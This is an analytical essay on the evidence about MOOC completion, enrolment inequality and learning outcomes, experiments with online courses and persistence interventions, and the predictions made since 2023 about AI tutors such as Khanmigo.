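Coursera's founders, Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng, and two colleagues argued in *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013) that the completion rate is a poor measure of a MOOC. They accepted that only about 5% of those who signed up for a typical Coursera course finished it. But they compared signing up to borrowing a library book, which nobody considers a failure if the borrower reads only a few chapters. The typical Coursera student signed up for four free courses, most of which required 5 to 15 hours a week. Some students also got a good deal out of a course without finishing it. About twice as many people watched at least 90% of the lectures as earned a certificate.

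The Harvard and MIT researchers similarly called certification rates "misleading and counterproductive indicators" of the impact of open courses in their first report, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Assessing online course enrollments* (2014), partly because many people without certificates had seen much of the material. In the report's first-year data, 43,196 of 841,687 registrations ended in a certificate. In another 35,937, the person viewed at least half the course without earning one. Counting both groups as successes raises the success rate only modestly, from 5% to 9% of registrations, or from 8% to 14% of the people who opened a course.

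Researchers had to ask students at the start to find out how many were only browsing. Reich (2014) surveyed nine Harvard courses with 290,606 registrants, of whom 79,525 answered. Of these, 56% planned to earn a certificate, and the rest planned to do some of the work, planned only to browse, or hadn't decided. Among those who planned to earn a certificate, 19.5% did, compared with 5% of all registrants. Intention predicted completion better than age, sex or education did. With these held constant, students who planned to finish were 4.5 times as likely to finish as those who planned to browse.

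Out of every 100 students who answered, about 13 earned a certificate and 87 did not. About 45 of those 87 had planned to earn one. The other 42 or so had not, so the library-book argument explains roughly half of the shortfall among these students.

Browsing was probably more common among the people who ignored the survey, as they were much less active in the courses. Ho and colleagues asked the same question in 35 Harvard and MIT courses and got almost the same answers: 57% of respondents planned to earn a certificate, and 24% of those did. For all participants, including the two thirds who didn't answer, they could say only that between a fifth and 57% had planned to earn one. Depending on where in that range the true figure lies, people who planned to earn a certificate made up between about 15% and 55% of those who didn't finish. Koller and her colleagues may therefore be right about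 most of the people who brought the completion rate down to 5%. But around four in five students who wanted a certificate still failed to get one.

Koller's team also thought that MOOC students came from two groups. Their statistical model of how many hours of lectures people watched had a committed group that left at a slow, steady rate and an uncommitted group that left at a fast, steady rate. In the median course, 92% of the committed group stayed through each further hour of video. Reich checked this against students' stated intentions and found that no group left at a steady rate. The risk of leaving differed between students with different plans, but it followed much the same pattern in each group. It was highest in the first few days, fell in the middle, and rose again towards the end. Nearly 10% of those who planned to finish left within days, and half had gone by 35% of the way through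 the course. In the average course, 6% of those who planned only to browse earned a certificate.

Paying for a certificate is a more convincing sign of intention than saying you intend to finish. In the first Coursera course to offer a paid certificate, 74% of the students who paid finished, compared with 9% of the rest. But they paid in the second or third week, after many less committed students had left. Among students who said a month into the course that they were highly committed, 96% of those who had paid finished, compared with 84% of those who hadn't, according to the EDUCAUSE Review article. So most of the original difference probably reflects who chooses to pay. About half of the people who paid for a Harvard or MIT certificate did not pass the course (see table).

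The logs cannot show why people left. Reich lists possible reasons, including that the course was too hard or too poor, that students had other commitments, and that they had already learned what they came for. Harvard surveyed students at the end of its courses, but few answered, and those who did had already stayed for months.

### Who came back, and from which countries

A student who abandons one course may return for another. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente grouped learners by the year they first registered and counted how many registered for a Harvard or MIT course again the following year.

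| First registered | New learners | Registered again the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 192,255 | 37.5% |
| 2013–14 | 755,800 | 27.2% |
| 2014–15 | 630,992 | 23.1% |
| 2015–16 | 1,108,858 | 11.7% |
| 2016–17 | 531,213 | 10.0% |

The return rate fell with every new group, and the number of new learners halved after 2016. Some of those who didn't return may have moved on to courses from other universities, which these data do not cover. The first students were probably also unusually enthusiastic about online courses. A small core of people used the courses regularly. Ho and colleagues found that in the first two years, 30% of participants opened more than one course and about 1% opened nine or more. But these figures show little sign of the lasting mass demand that the original business plan relied on.

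Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente grouped students' countries by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which rates countries on health, education and standard of living. Countries in the "very high" group, where roughly a fifth of the world's people live, accounted for 59% of registrations in 2012–13, 66% in 2013–14 and 56% in 2017–18. The "low" group's share stayed between about 2% and 4%. The article's supplementary data show that very highly developed countries contributed 62% of the growth in yearly registrations up to the peak in 2015–16, so its statement that growth was concentrated almost entirely in the most affluent countries is too strong.

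Over time, registrants from the least developed countries fell behind those from the most developed in earning certificates. In 2012–13 they earned certificates slightly more often, at 6.3% against 5.2%. Two years later they earned them less often, at 2.6% against 3.5%. By 2017–18, when nearly all certificates cost money, the rates were 0.5% and 1.5%, and students from the least developed countries earned 298 certificates in total. Charging for certificates cannot have started the reversal, because the reversal came first, but charging probably made the difference larger.

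### Family background in the United States

In the first two years of Harvard and MIT MOOCs, according to Ho and colleagues, 69% of participants already had a bachelor's degree, the median age was 28 and 30% were women. Among those who answered a question about teaching, 39% were or had been teachers, and some of them may have passed on what they learned to students who are not in the course records. Having a degree made little difference to finishing. With age, sex and location held constant, graduates were 0.8 percentage points more likely to earn a certificate, compared with a baseline of 6.5%.

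A person's own degree is a rough guide to their social background, especially if they are too young to have one. Hansen and Reich therefore looked at where American participants lived and how educated their parents were. Their data cover 68 courses offered between 2012 and 2014. They matched the mailing addresses that 164,198 Americans aged 13 to 69 had given edX to census block groups, which are neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people whose typical income and education are known. They compared these neighbourhoods with those of Americans in general. About 43% of American participants in this age range gave no usable address, but a check based on the location of their internet connections suggested that leaving them out changed the results little.

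The median household income in MOOC participants' neighbourhoods averaged $69,641, which was $11,998 more than the national average. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was $23,181. Participants also lived in richer neighbourhoods than other people in the same state or county, so regional differences in income don't fully explain the gap. They tended to live in more densely populated places than other Americans, which suggests that the courses did not mainly reach people far from good schools and universities.

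The next table shows how the odds of taking part, and participants' odds of earning a certificate, varied with background. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each figure is the factor by which the odds change when the background measure rises by one standard deviation, so 1.00 would mean no difference.

| Measure of background | Ages | Taking part | Earning a certificate |
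|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood income | 13–69 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Neighbourhood income | 13–17 | 1.59 | 1.13 |
| Neighbourhood education | 13–69 | 1.95 | 1.07 |
| Neighbourhood education | 13–17 | 2.09 | 1.32 |
| Parents' education | 13–17 | 2.97 | 1.28 |

So few teenagers took part that the odds of taking part are practically the same as the chance. A teenager whose parents had about three more years of education than another's was therefore about three times as likely to take part. Parents' education had less influence on who finished. Among teenagers in the same course, those with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate. If 5% of the others earned one, about 8% of those with a college-educated parent would have. Most of the inequality was therefore in who enrolled, although the courses were free and open to all.

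The gaps are larger among teenagers partly because their background is easier to measure. Most live with their parents, so their address is a better guide to their family's income. A 25-year-old from a rich family may rent a room in a cheap area, which makes differences between adults look smaller than they are. Hansen and Reich found that average neighbourhood income dropped sharply between ages 17 and 18, presumably because people were leaving home.

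Addresses cannot explain everything, however. Students with a college-educated parent were more likely to earn certificates, and this advantage was also larger among the young, in a comparison that doesn't depend on where anyone lives. Teenagers may need more help from adults to keep going with a university course, and college-educated parents may be better able to give it. Adults who sign up have often been to university themselves, whatever their parents' education. The result for teenagers' parents is less certain than the others because it is based on only 2,112 cases of a teenager taking a course.

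Hansen and Reich compared MOOC participants with the American population as a whole, not with the students Harvard and MIT admit to their campuses, who may well come from even richer families. Free courses could therefore have given these universities a broader audience than before while still reaching better-off people first.

### A survey with the opposite result

A survey of 1,400 MOOC users aged 18 to 35 in three developing countries (Colombia, the Philippines and South Africa) gives a very different impression. The American aid agency USAID funded the survey, which Garrido, Koepke and Andersen (2016) reported in *The Advancing MOOCs for Development Initiative*. They classed 80% of the users as having low or middle incomes. 49% of users had earned a certificate in at least one course, and another 30% had completed a course without a certificate. Women were more likely to finish than men.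 The most common reason for taking a course was to gain skills for work.

The survey's completion figures are not comparable with those from edX, because Garrido and colleagues counted anyone who had ever finished a course, whereas the edX figures are shares of all courses started. Someone who starts ten courses and finishes one counts as a completer in the survey, but adds one completion and nine unfinished courses to the edX data. The survey also relied on people's own accounts, with no logs to check them against.

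The recruitment method probably raised the figures further. No list of MOOC users existed, so the researchers used snowball sampling, in which contacts lead to further contacts. Local partners advertised the survey on websites, mailing lists and social media, and sent interviewers with tablets to libraries, universities and youth organisations. They recruited several users through universities, vocational schools and government training agencies, where a student may have a teacher or an employer expecting her to finish. Only 2% of respondents had registered for a course and never begun one, while about half of edX registrations ended that way. Part of this difference arises because the survey figure is a share of people and the edX figure is a share of registrations. People who signed up once and forgot are also unlikely to answer a survey for MOOC users.

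The problem with the income figure is that the researchers set separate income bands for each country, with no high band for the Philippines. Every Filipino who reported an income was therefore counted as low or middle income. In Colombia, the middle band stretched to ten times the minimum wage. About 90% of respondents had internet access at home, compared with 36% of all Colombian households and 23% of Filipino ones, according to the country profiles in the same report.

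Almost half of the Filipino users and almost 40% of the South African ones fell in the low band, a result that does not depend on the missing band. This is good evidence that many young people with modest incomes use and finish MOOCs, though it cannot show what share of users they make up. It is consistent with the edX data, in which countries with "medium" development produced about 400,000 registrations in 2017–18, a minority of the total.

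Garrido and colleagues also surveyed 2,254 people who had never taken a MOOC. Among those who knew about MOOCs, half gave lack of time as a reason, while only 4% mentioned lacking a computer and 2% lacking the skills to use one. This sample has the same weaknesses as the sample of users, and it probably missed many people without internet access. But it does suggest that lack of access wasn't the main obstacle for fairly well-connected young adults.

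### What the logs cannot show

None of these figures measures learning. EdX researchers said this about certificates, according to The PIE News' *MOOC certifications not a measure of learning say edX researchers*. They suggested judging courses partly by how many of the students who wanted a certificate earned one, and by how many decided to earn one after first planning not to. Those would be fairer measures of persistence, but a persistent student may have known much of the material already. About a fifth of the teachers who answered Ho and colleagues' survey had taught the subject of the course they were taking. Conversely, someone who watched a single lecture and understood an idea she needed for work looks much like someone who learned nothing in the logs of the course.

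The logs also don't show what students would have done without the course. They might have spent the 29 hours that a typical certificate took on a textbook, another course or television. Since most participants already had a degree, many could probably have learned the material another way. This also makes the courses' effect on inequality harder to judge. Teenagers from better-educated families were more likely to earn certificates, but if they would have learned the same things at school or at home, the courses may have added little to what they knew. A teenager with no such alternative might have gained far more from earning the same certificate.

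## Experiments on what MOOC and online students learned

Few studies of MOOCs both test what students learned and compare their results with those of similar students who learned another way. The better comparisons come from online courses that colleges ran for credit, where students take exams anyway and the college has results from the same course on campus.

### A physics course with tests before and after

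In the summer of 2013, an MIT group ran Mechanics ReView, a free edX course for people who had already studied Newton's laws at school. For *Learning in an Introductory Physics MOOC*, Colvin, Champaign and colleagues (2014) gave students the same 15 mostly conceptual questions at the beginning and near the end. They hid the first test after several weeks so that nobody could study from it.

They measured improvement as a *normalised gain*, which is the share of the missing marks that students pick up:

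normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class that goes from 40% to 58% has picked up 18 of the 60 points it was missing, a gain of 0.30. A class that goes from 80% to 86% has picked up 6 of 20, also a gain of 0.30. Physics teachers have used this measure for decades. In a 1998 survey of about 6,000 students, Richard Hake found typical gains of 0.23 in lecture courses and 0.48 in courses where students worked on problems and discussed them in class. The MOOC students' gain was 0.31, which is higher than in any of Hake's 14 lecture courses but would put the MOOC in the bottom tenth of the courses with problem-solving and discussion.

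Colvin and colleagues then sorted the students by education, by preparation in mathematics and physics, by skill in the course and by whether they taught physics. None of the nine groups had a normalised gain significantly different from 0.31. Weaker students were missing more marks at first, so an equal normalised gain means that they gained more points. A second analysis, which adjusted for students answering different questions, put the improvement at about 0.4 SD for both strong and weak students. That figure isn't comparable with the effects found in randomised trials, because it includes everything that changed between the two tests. Students could also look things up during both tests, and they consulted the course materials more often during the second.

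Dropout is a bigger problem. About 17,000 people signed up, 3,899 tried at least one question on the first test, and 1,117 tried at least one on the second. The closest comparison with Hake's courses uses the 419 students (2.5% of those who signed up) who answered all six questions about force and motion on both tests. Colvin and colleagues accept that the people who left may have been learning less, but argue that comparisons between groups are still fairly safe because every group was unusually motivated.

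That argument works only if dropout was similar in every group. Suppose that 1,000 well-prepared and 1,000 poorly prepared students sign up, and that 100 of the first group and 20 of the second stay to the end. If everyone who stays improves equally, the test results show the same average gain for both groups, even though five times as many well-prepared students have benefited. The study is good evidence that weaker students can learn from a MOOC if they keep going, but it doesn't show whether a MOOC narrows or widens the gap among everyone who starts.

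According to the paper's subtitle, an on-campus class learned equally. This part of the study compared the homework of MOOC students with that of 35 MIT students, most of whom were retaking mechanics after a poor grade. The campus students spent four hours a week working in small groups with staff, but they averaged about 1 standard deviation below the MOOC students and did not catch up. Because the campus group was small and so different from the MOOC students, this is weak evidence that the four hours added nothing. In early results from two other physics MOOCs, the gain was smaller at Georgia Tech and larger, on force and motion, at the University of Colorado, so the gain of 0.31 describes one course rather than MOOCs in general.

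### The San Jose State pilot

In the spring of 2013, San Jose State University and Udacity tried MOOC-style teaching on students much like those the MOOC founders had hoped to reach. They offered remedial algebra, college algebra and elementary statistics for credit. The Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State will suspend online courses offered with Udacity* (2013) gives the price as $150 a course. University staff taught the courses, and Udacity hired mentors who answered questions online and telephoned students who were falling behind.

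*Preliminary Summary SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project* (Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues, 2013) covers the 213 students who stayed long enough to pass or fail. Of these, 98 already attended San José State University and 115 came from outside it, including 44 from a high school where 79% of students were economically disadvantaged. All the university's own students in remedial algebra had failed the course before. The table shows pass rates, excluding students who withdrew. For remedial algebra, the campus figures cover only students repeating the course.

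| Course | Campus classes | Udacity: university's own students | Udacity: outside students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 34–54% (2004–09) | 30% | 16% |
| College algebra | 52–76% (2010–13) | 50% | 17% |
| Statistics | 71–80% (2010–13) | 54% | 47% |

The Udacity students did worse in every course, but some of the groups were very small. Only 16 of the university's own students completed college algebra, and eight of them passed, so chance alone could have moved that 50% pass rate by more than 20 points in either direction. The statistics result is more reliable. Nineteen of 35 students passed, compared with about 26 who would have passed at the rate of a typical campus class.

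Even there, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching online, because nobody assigned students to the two formats at random. The outside students had no campus equivalent. Many of those from the high school had no computer at home and could study only in the school's lab, where at first there was no teacher in the room. Mentors thought many of them were not ready for the material, and said that five students received about half of all the words the mentors typed. There were also organisational failures. Students had to use two websites, and one student told the researchers she had missed an exam because the instructions had gone to her spam folder.

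Firmin and colleagues concluded that effort mattered more than anything else they measured, including students' backgrounds. Of those who submitted fewer problem sets than the median, 10% passed, compared with 56% of the rest. But a student who is lost, or who has no computer, will also submit fewer problem sets, so controlling for effort hides part of the disadvantage the researchers were looking for. Their suggestion that deadlines help is plausible, because statistics, the course with compulsory weekly assignments, had the best results. Its students may also have been better prepared, though.

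The university and Udacity suspended the programme in July. A month later, the Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State online experiment sees better results* (2013) reported that the share of students earning at least a C had risen in the summer courses from 50.5% to 83% in statistics and from 25.4% to 72.6% in college algebra. Remedial algebra had barely improved, from 24% to nearly 30%. The blog e-Literate warned that the summer courses had drawn different students, who were largely better prepared. *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (Waters, 2013) reports that overall retention fell from 83% in the spring to 60% in the summer, partly because the university had made it easier to drop out. If the summer pass rates exclude students who withdrew, as the spring rates in the table do, they rose partly because struggling students left before they could fail.

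The later history of the statistics course suggests that the online format was not the main problem. San Jose State University (2017) describes turning the MOOC into an online course for students already enrolled there. Laraway, Bathurst and colleagues later compared the Udacity versions of statistics and psychology with campus classes and redesigned online courses. The first Udacity courses had the worst results, while the redesigned online courses and the campus classes had similar pass rates.

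### A randomised trial in Russia

A randomised trial removes the problem of different students choosing different formats. Chirikov, Semenova and colleagues (2020), in *Online education platforms scale college STEM instruction with equivalent learning outcomes at lower cost*, ran one with 325 engineering students at three Russian universities who were due to take a course in engineering mechanics or construction materials. They randomly assigned the students to take it in person, entirely online, or in a blended form, with online lectures from a leading university and discussion classes taught by their own university. The online material came from Russia's national MOOC platform.

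Final exam scores were about the same in all three groups. The online students scored around 7 percentage points higher on coursework, probably because the platform gave them several attempts at each assignment. Here too, practice scores were a poor guide to learning. Students who worked entirely online were slightly less satisfied with the course. The researchers estimated that the blended format cost 15–19% less per student than teaching in person, and the online format about 80% less, mainly because it needed far less of the local lecturers' time.

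With roughly a hundred students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 SD, and perhaps one of 0.2 SD, so "about the same" rules out only a large loss or gain. A university with too few qualified lecturers might accept a small loss for such savings. The trial does not support the stronger hope that lectures from the best universities would teach students much better than their own lecturers did.

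The Russian and San Jose results can both be right because the studies tested different things. The Russian students had already got into an engineering programme and needed the course for their degree. Whichever format they were assigned, they had the university's timetable, classmates and exams, so only the teaching changed. In San Jose, much more changed at once, and many of the students had either failed the subject before or never been to college. Together, the two studies suggest that online lectures can replace campus lectures with little loss of learning when students are prepared and have strong reasons to finish. They provide much less evidence about students without those advantages.

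### Which students do worse online

Firmin and colleagues put the San Jose results in context by describing the same pattern in earlier research. A 2009 US Department of Education review found no significant difference on average between online and traditional courses, and a small advantage for courses that mixed the two. But when Jaggars and Bailey looked separately at students at risk of failing, they found lower achievement online.

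The largest study of the question, by Xu and Jaggars (2013), examined about 500,000 course enrolments by 41,000 students in Washington State. Students of every type got lower grades in online courses and were less likely to complete them. The drop was largest for men, younger students, Black students and those with weaker academic records. It was larger still in classes with a high proportion of students from the groups that adapted badly to online courses.

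Xu and Jaggars did not run an experiment, and students may choose online courses in terms when they are short of time for other reasons. They reduced this problem by comparing the same students' results in online and in-person courses. They couldn't distinguish online courses by quality of design or amount of support. Grades are also a rougher measure of learning than a common exam.

Xu and Jaggars's finding that weaker students lose more seems to conflict with the equal gains in the MIT physics course, probably because the two studies counted different students. Colvin and colleagues could test only those who reached the end, whereas Xu and Jaggars included students who gave up, and giving up is one of the main ways students do badly online.

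### Students who would not otherwise have studied

Comparing online and campus grades assumes that the student would otherwise have taken the campus course. Some students would otherwise have taken no course, and for them even a somewhat worse course is a gain. In *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019) tested this using Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science. Georgia Tech created the degree with Udacity and charged about $7,000 for it, a fraction of the campus price.

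In the first admissions round, Georgia Tech's staff read applications in order of undergraduate grades and stopped once they had filled the places. This happened to produce a cut-off at a grade average of 3.26, which applicants didn't know about. People with 3.25 and 3.27 are practically the same, so any jump in later study at the cut-off is almost certainly due to the offer of a place. (Researchers call comparing people on either side of a cut-off a *regression discontinuity*.) Applicants just above the cut-off were much more likely to be enrolled in a degree. Those just below it rarely found another one, so the programme was adding students rather than taking them from other universities.

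Most of the demand came from mid-career Americans, whereas applicants to the campus degree were typically young, and many came from abroad. Goodman and colleagues estimated that this one programme would raise the number of Americans earning master's degrees in computer science by about 7% a year.

This is the best evidence that online courses can widen access in the sense the MOOC founders meant, by enrolling people who otherwise would not have studied. But it concerns a paid, selective degree programme for graduates, and it shows the effect only for applicants near the cut-off. The study measures enrolment but not how much the extra students learned.

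In undergraduate education, wider access can come with weaker results. *Online biology degree program broadens access for women, first-generation to college* reports that an online biology degree also drew more low-income students, but that disparities in grades remained. It cites an earlier comparison of 174 online and 440 campus biology students at a large public university in the southwestern United States, in which more of the online students had grown up in low-income households, worked more than 21 hours a week or cared for family members. Such circumstances can make a campus timetable hard to manage, and some of them may well lower students' grades too.

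### Attempts to keep students going

Many MOOC students who wanted a certificate never earned one, so researchers looked for cheap ways to help them persist. In 2017 they seemed to have found some in two sets of experiments.

Students from less developed countries completed courses at lower rates than others. Poor internet connections and weaker schooling are obvious explanations. Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues (2017), in *Closing Global Achievement Gaps in MOOCs*, suggested another, which MIT News describes as "social identity threat", the feeling of being unwelcome or the fear of being thought less capable because of one's group. Such worries can take up attention that a student needs for learning. In two studies a year apart, the team randomly assigned students to short writing activities at the start of a course. In the "value relevance" activity, students picked values important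 to them and wrote about how taking the course reflected them. Stanford News' *Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, Stanford research finds* reported that activities of this kind could help close the gap between countries.

The other idea was to get students to plan. *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses* (Yeomans and Reich, 2017) added questions to the survey at the start of three Harvard courses, asking students how they intended to fit in the work. Completion rose by 29% in relative terms, which would take a completion rate of 20% to about 26%. That is still a remarkable effect for a few survey questions. In 2016, however, Baker and colleagues had emailed students a prompt to schedule their work and found a small negative effect.

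The researchers then worked together on a much larger test, trying five such activities on 269,169 students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford between September 2016 and May 2019. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reports that they expected medium to large effects, like those in the earlier studies. They published their hypotheses before each wave of data came in, so they could not change them to fit the results. Reich told Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, that the team had planned to work for six to nine months, then publish "and be heroes".

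None of the five activities significantly raised completion overall. The planning exercises made students more active for the first week or two, but the effect was gone by the end of the course. Kizilcec and colleagues conclude that expanding such activities from a few courses to many can shrink their average effect roughly tenfold.

One result partly held up. According to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs*, the value-relevance activity raised completion among students from less developed countries by almost 3% in both years, but only in courses where those students were already far behind the others. In some courses without such a gap, it had the opposite effect. Because the result appeared in both years, it is more believable than a pattern found once by searching through subgroups. But it is hard to use, because an instructor would need to know before the course began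 whether a gap would appear, and the team's machine-learning models could hardly predict that. Letting an algorithm choose an activity for each student using the first year's data worked no better than random assignment or no activity at all.

### Why effects shrink when programmes grow

The researchers' own explanation is that the early experiments took place in a handful of courses that happened to suit the activities, while most other courses did not. Kizilcec told Young that findings can carry over to new settings "as long as we can understand the conditions in which they apply". Reich criticised research funders for treating evidence as a progression from a design to a small pilot and then to larger trials. He would rather they ask what would have to change for something that works in one place to work in another.

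If an activity raises completion by 3 points in a third of courses, lowers it by 1 point in another third and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is about 0.7 points. A pilot in one of the courses where it helps would correctly measure a 3-point gain, but a college that adopted the activity across all its courses would see only the smaller average gain.

Chance can also inflate published effects, even where context makes no difference. Suppose that an activity really raises completion by 2 points, and that a small trial has a standard error of 3 points, so its estimates typically miss by about that much. An estimate must be about 6 points or more to be statistically significant. Roughly one such trial in ten will reach that threshold by luck, and it will overstate the effect at least threefold. If journals and funders notice mainly the significant results, the published effects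 will be too large even when every researcher has been honest. Repeating the trial with many more students will then make the effect appear to shrink, although it was never that large. It is hard to tell how much of the tenfold drop came from chance and how much from context, but some drop was to be expected because the 2017 effects were the reason for running the larger study.

A third possibility is that students did the activities less well than the designers expected. Cho, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?*, read plans written by MOOC students. Only a quarter of the students named a time of day for studying, and they were more likely to finish the course. They may have been more organised to begin with, so this doesn't prove that a better planning prompt would work. The Learning Scientists' *When Theory Falls Short* describes a similar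 pattern in a MOOC trial of a module on study strategies. Access to the module alone did not help students, but those who worked through it earned higher grades and got further in the course. Only the result for access is a fair test, since students chose whether to work through the module.

The same shrinkage appears elsewhere in education, including in human tutoring programmes, and is one likely reason why the largest trials in Kraft's collection had such a small median effect. A promising small trial is a good reason to run a larger one, but its estimate is usually higher than the effect the larger trial will find. The estimate should be lowered most when the small trial covered only one or two courses, when its estimate was imprecise, or when it became known because its result was striking.

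## What has been predicted for AI tutors since 2023

At an education technology conference in April 2023, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could". His foundation had been funding American education for 23 years. In the same conversation, he called over-optimism about technology in education "constant". He explained that pilots often mislead because their organisers happen to pick talented teachers, who would get better results with almost any programme. Teachers who never wanted the programme may get much less from it.

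To score a prediction like that, a reader needs to know what result would count as success and by when. Forecasts of what the software will be able to do tend to be clearer on both points than forecasts of what students will learn.

### A tutor for every student

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, made the best-known prediction in his 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, soon after the launch of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo. He said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", and that every student on the planet would get an "amazing personal tutor" and every teacher an AI assistant. He cited Bloom's finding that personal tutoring produced a gain of two standard deviations, which he said could make an average student exceptional.

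Khan set no deadline in the talk, and he ended it more cautiously than he began, saying only that "we together have a chance" of solving Bloom's problem of how to give everyone the benefits of a personal tutor at a reasonable cost. Success could therefore mean that every student has access to a tutor, that the tutor is as good as promised, or that students gain 2 SD. Khanmigo could achieve the first two without producing gains close to 2 SD.

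Khan's evidence was a series of demonstrations of Khanmigo, which a few thousand people were using by then. In one, the software detected a student's algebra mistake, prompted the student to explain their reasoning, and suggested that they had forgotten to multiply both terms in a bracket by −2. This is good evidence of what the software can do. But the student in a demonstration always replies, so it doesn't show how many students would reply in ordinary use.

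Khan repeated the prediction in his 2024 book, *Brave New Words*, and added that the tutors would be affordable. The book came out 14 months after Khanmigo's first release. The writer John Warner pointed out that this left no time to collect data on how students were using Khanmigo.

### Gates's forecasts

Gates was more willing to give dates. In a March 2023 essay, reported by NDTV, he wrote that AI could transform education within five to ten years by tailoring material to each student. At the conference a month later, he predicted that within 18 months AI would be helping teachers by giving feedback on students' writing, and that it would also become much better at mathematics. ChatGPT could not reliably multiply at the time. Gates explained that a language model used the same amount of computation for each piece of text, however hard the problem was, and he expected developers to fix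 this over the following year.

Both forecasts came true roughly on time. By December 2024, John Bailey, a fellow at the think tank American Enterprise Institute, had described Khanmigo giving students feedback on their essays and a new OpenAI model setting records in mathematics and reasoning.

Gates set later dates for his predictions about education itself. He thought AI could be the first technology to bring a meaningful benefit in education within its first five years, or by about 2028. In 2025 he said that "great tutoring" would become free and commonplace over the next decade (Fortune, 2025). He did not specify how large a benefit would be meaningful or how to tell great tutoring from ordinary tutoring.

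He did foresee the main obstacle, student motivation. At the 2023 conference, he said that AI would not immediately help with it, and that only "a very, very small percentage" of students had been persistent enough to make full use of unlimited online practice. Gates and Khan discussed the same problem on the podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, where Gates called Khan's tools "a miracle for the 10-15% most motivated" and asked how to draw in the other 85%. So the two most prominent optimists knew that most students might not use a good free tool, but they left this out of their headline predictions.

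Gates became more worried during 2026. In his January letter, reproduced in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), he wrote that he had seen personalised learning with AI at first hand in New Jersey and that it "will be game changing as we scale it for the world". By late August, he was warning that the same tool "could also lead to many people learning less", according to *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026). He cited a 2025 study that found less critical thinking among heavier users of AI, especially younger ones. The study is weak support for his warning, because people who think less critically may be more willing to rely on AI in the first place.

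His view of AI's effect on inequality changed too. In 2023 he said that AI "should be a leveler" in health and education. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would be "either the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". The later prediction covers both extremes but leaves out a small effect in either direction, which is the most likely outcome if AI tutors turn out like most educational programmes.

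### The case that students won't use them

Bailey and Warner argued over Khan's book in *AI Tutors*, published in the magazine *Education Next* in December 2024. Bailey concedes that teachers have heard promises of personalised learning for decades and have repeatedly been disappointed. He thinks AI is different because it gives people expertise they can apply to their own problem, whereas books and the internet gave them information. He also cites early experiments with encouraging results, and expects the models to overcome many of their weaknesses "in short order". He predicts that AI tutors will soon remember a student's earlier work, see and hear the student, and become better at motivating her.

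Most of these are again predictions about software, and some have taken longer to come true than Bailey implied. In May 2024, Khan published a video in which an AI tutor watched his son draw and talked with him about the drawing. In his 2026 post, Khan wrote that models were only just beginning to manage this outside a demonstration. Bailey gave no date by which students would learn more, and acknowledged that Khan's vision might not be fully realised in the immediate future.

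Warner, who taught writing for more than 20 years, based his prediction on the history of teaching machines. In the 1920s and 1930s, Sidney Pressey tried to make a success of an "Automatic Teacher" that rewarded correct answers with candy, but failed. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried again in the 1950s. More recently, Amplify spent $1 billion of Rupert Murdoch's money before settling for a smaller role in whole-class lessons, and IBM gave up on a tutor based on its Watson system after five years. Warner argued that all these machines followed the same plan, in which the software works out what a student knows, chooses the next exercise and measures the result. He expected the plan to fail again because it depends on the student doing the exercise. The head of IBM's project had similarly said that his team overlooked engagement.

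Warner supported the argument with a 2024 Gallup survey of what got students excited about learning. Sixty per cent chose an interesting topic and 60% chose a teacher who made it exciting, but only 23% chose a lesson that used technology. The survey covered technology in general, so students might feel differently about a tutor that talks with them.

Warner's prediction that Khan's plan would "crash into the reality of human behavior" has no date or threshold either, but it is easier to check than Khan's, because it would be wrong if a large majority of students in ordinary schools came to use an AI tutor seriously. This forecast has held up better than his account of what the software could do. He wrote that working out why a student made a mistake requires judgment, which language models are incapable of. But in the Tennessee exchange about the triangle, Khanmigo recognised that the student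 had calculated the area of a rectangle.

### Predictions about gaps

Jessie Woolley-Wilson, who interviewed Gates at the 2023 conference and ran the mathematics software company DreamBox Learning, expected students to need new skills, such as asking AI good questions and judging whether a confident answer is correct. She raised the concern that AI might widen the gap between advantaged students and others if advantaged students learned these skills and large numbers of the others did not.

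Gates replied that new technology always goes first to people who can pay for it, that governments and charities should make up the difference, and that AI would become very cheap. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of an access gap, but Woolley-Wilson was also describing a usage gap, which lower prices would not close.

Khan has made the opposite prediction, that keeping AI out of schools would widen gaps. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he argues that families with time and money will always find good tutoring at home, so a ban would mainly take help away from poorer students. This would be true only if poorer students benefited from the tutor when their school provided it, and an earlier result gives some reason to doubt that. Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* describes a 2025 study which found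 that classes learned slightly faster when their teachers used Khan Academy, but that lower-performing students gained little or nothing. The study covers a period before Khanmigo, and low-performing students are not always poor. Neither Khan nor Woolley-Wilson said when the effects they predicted would appear.

### Khanmigo from launch to redesign

Khanmigo is the best case for checking these predictions because its founder, Sal Khan, made large claims for it and later discussed publicly how they had turned out. In the summer of 2022, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI offered Khan early access to GPT-4, hoping that Khan Academy would show what the model could do for education. Khan Academy built Khanmigo on GPT-4 and released a first version in March 2023. The number of school students it reached later grew from 40,000 to 700,000 in one year.

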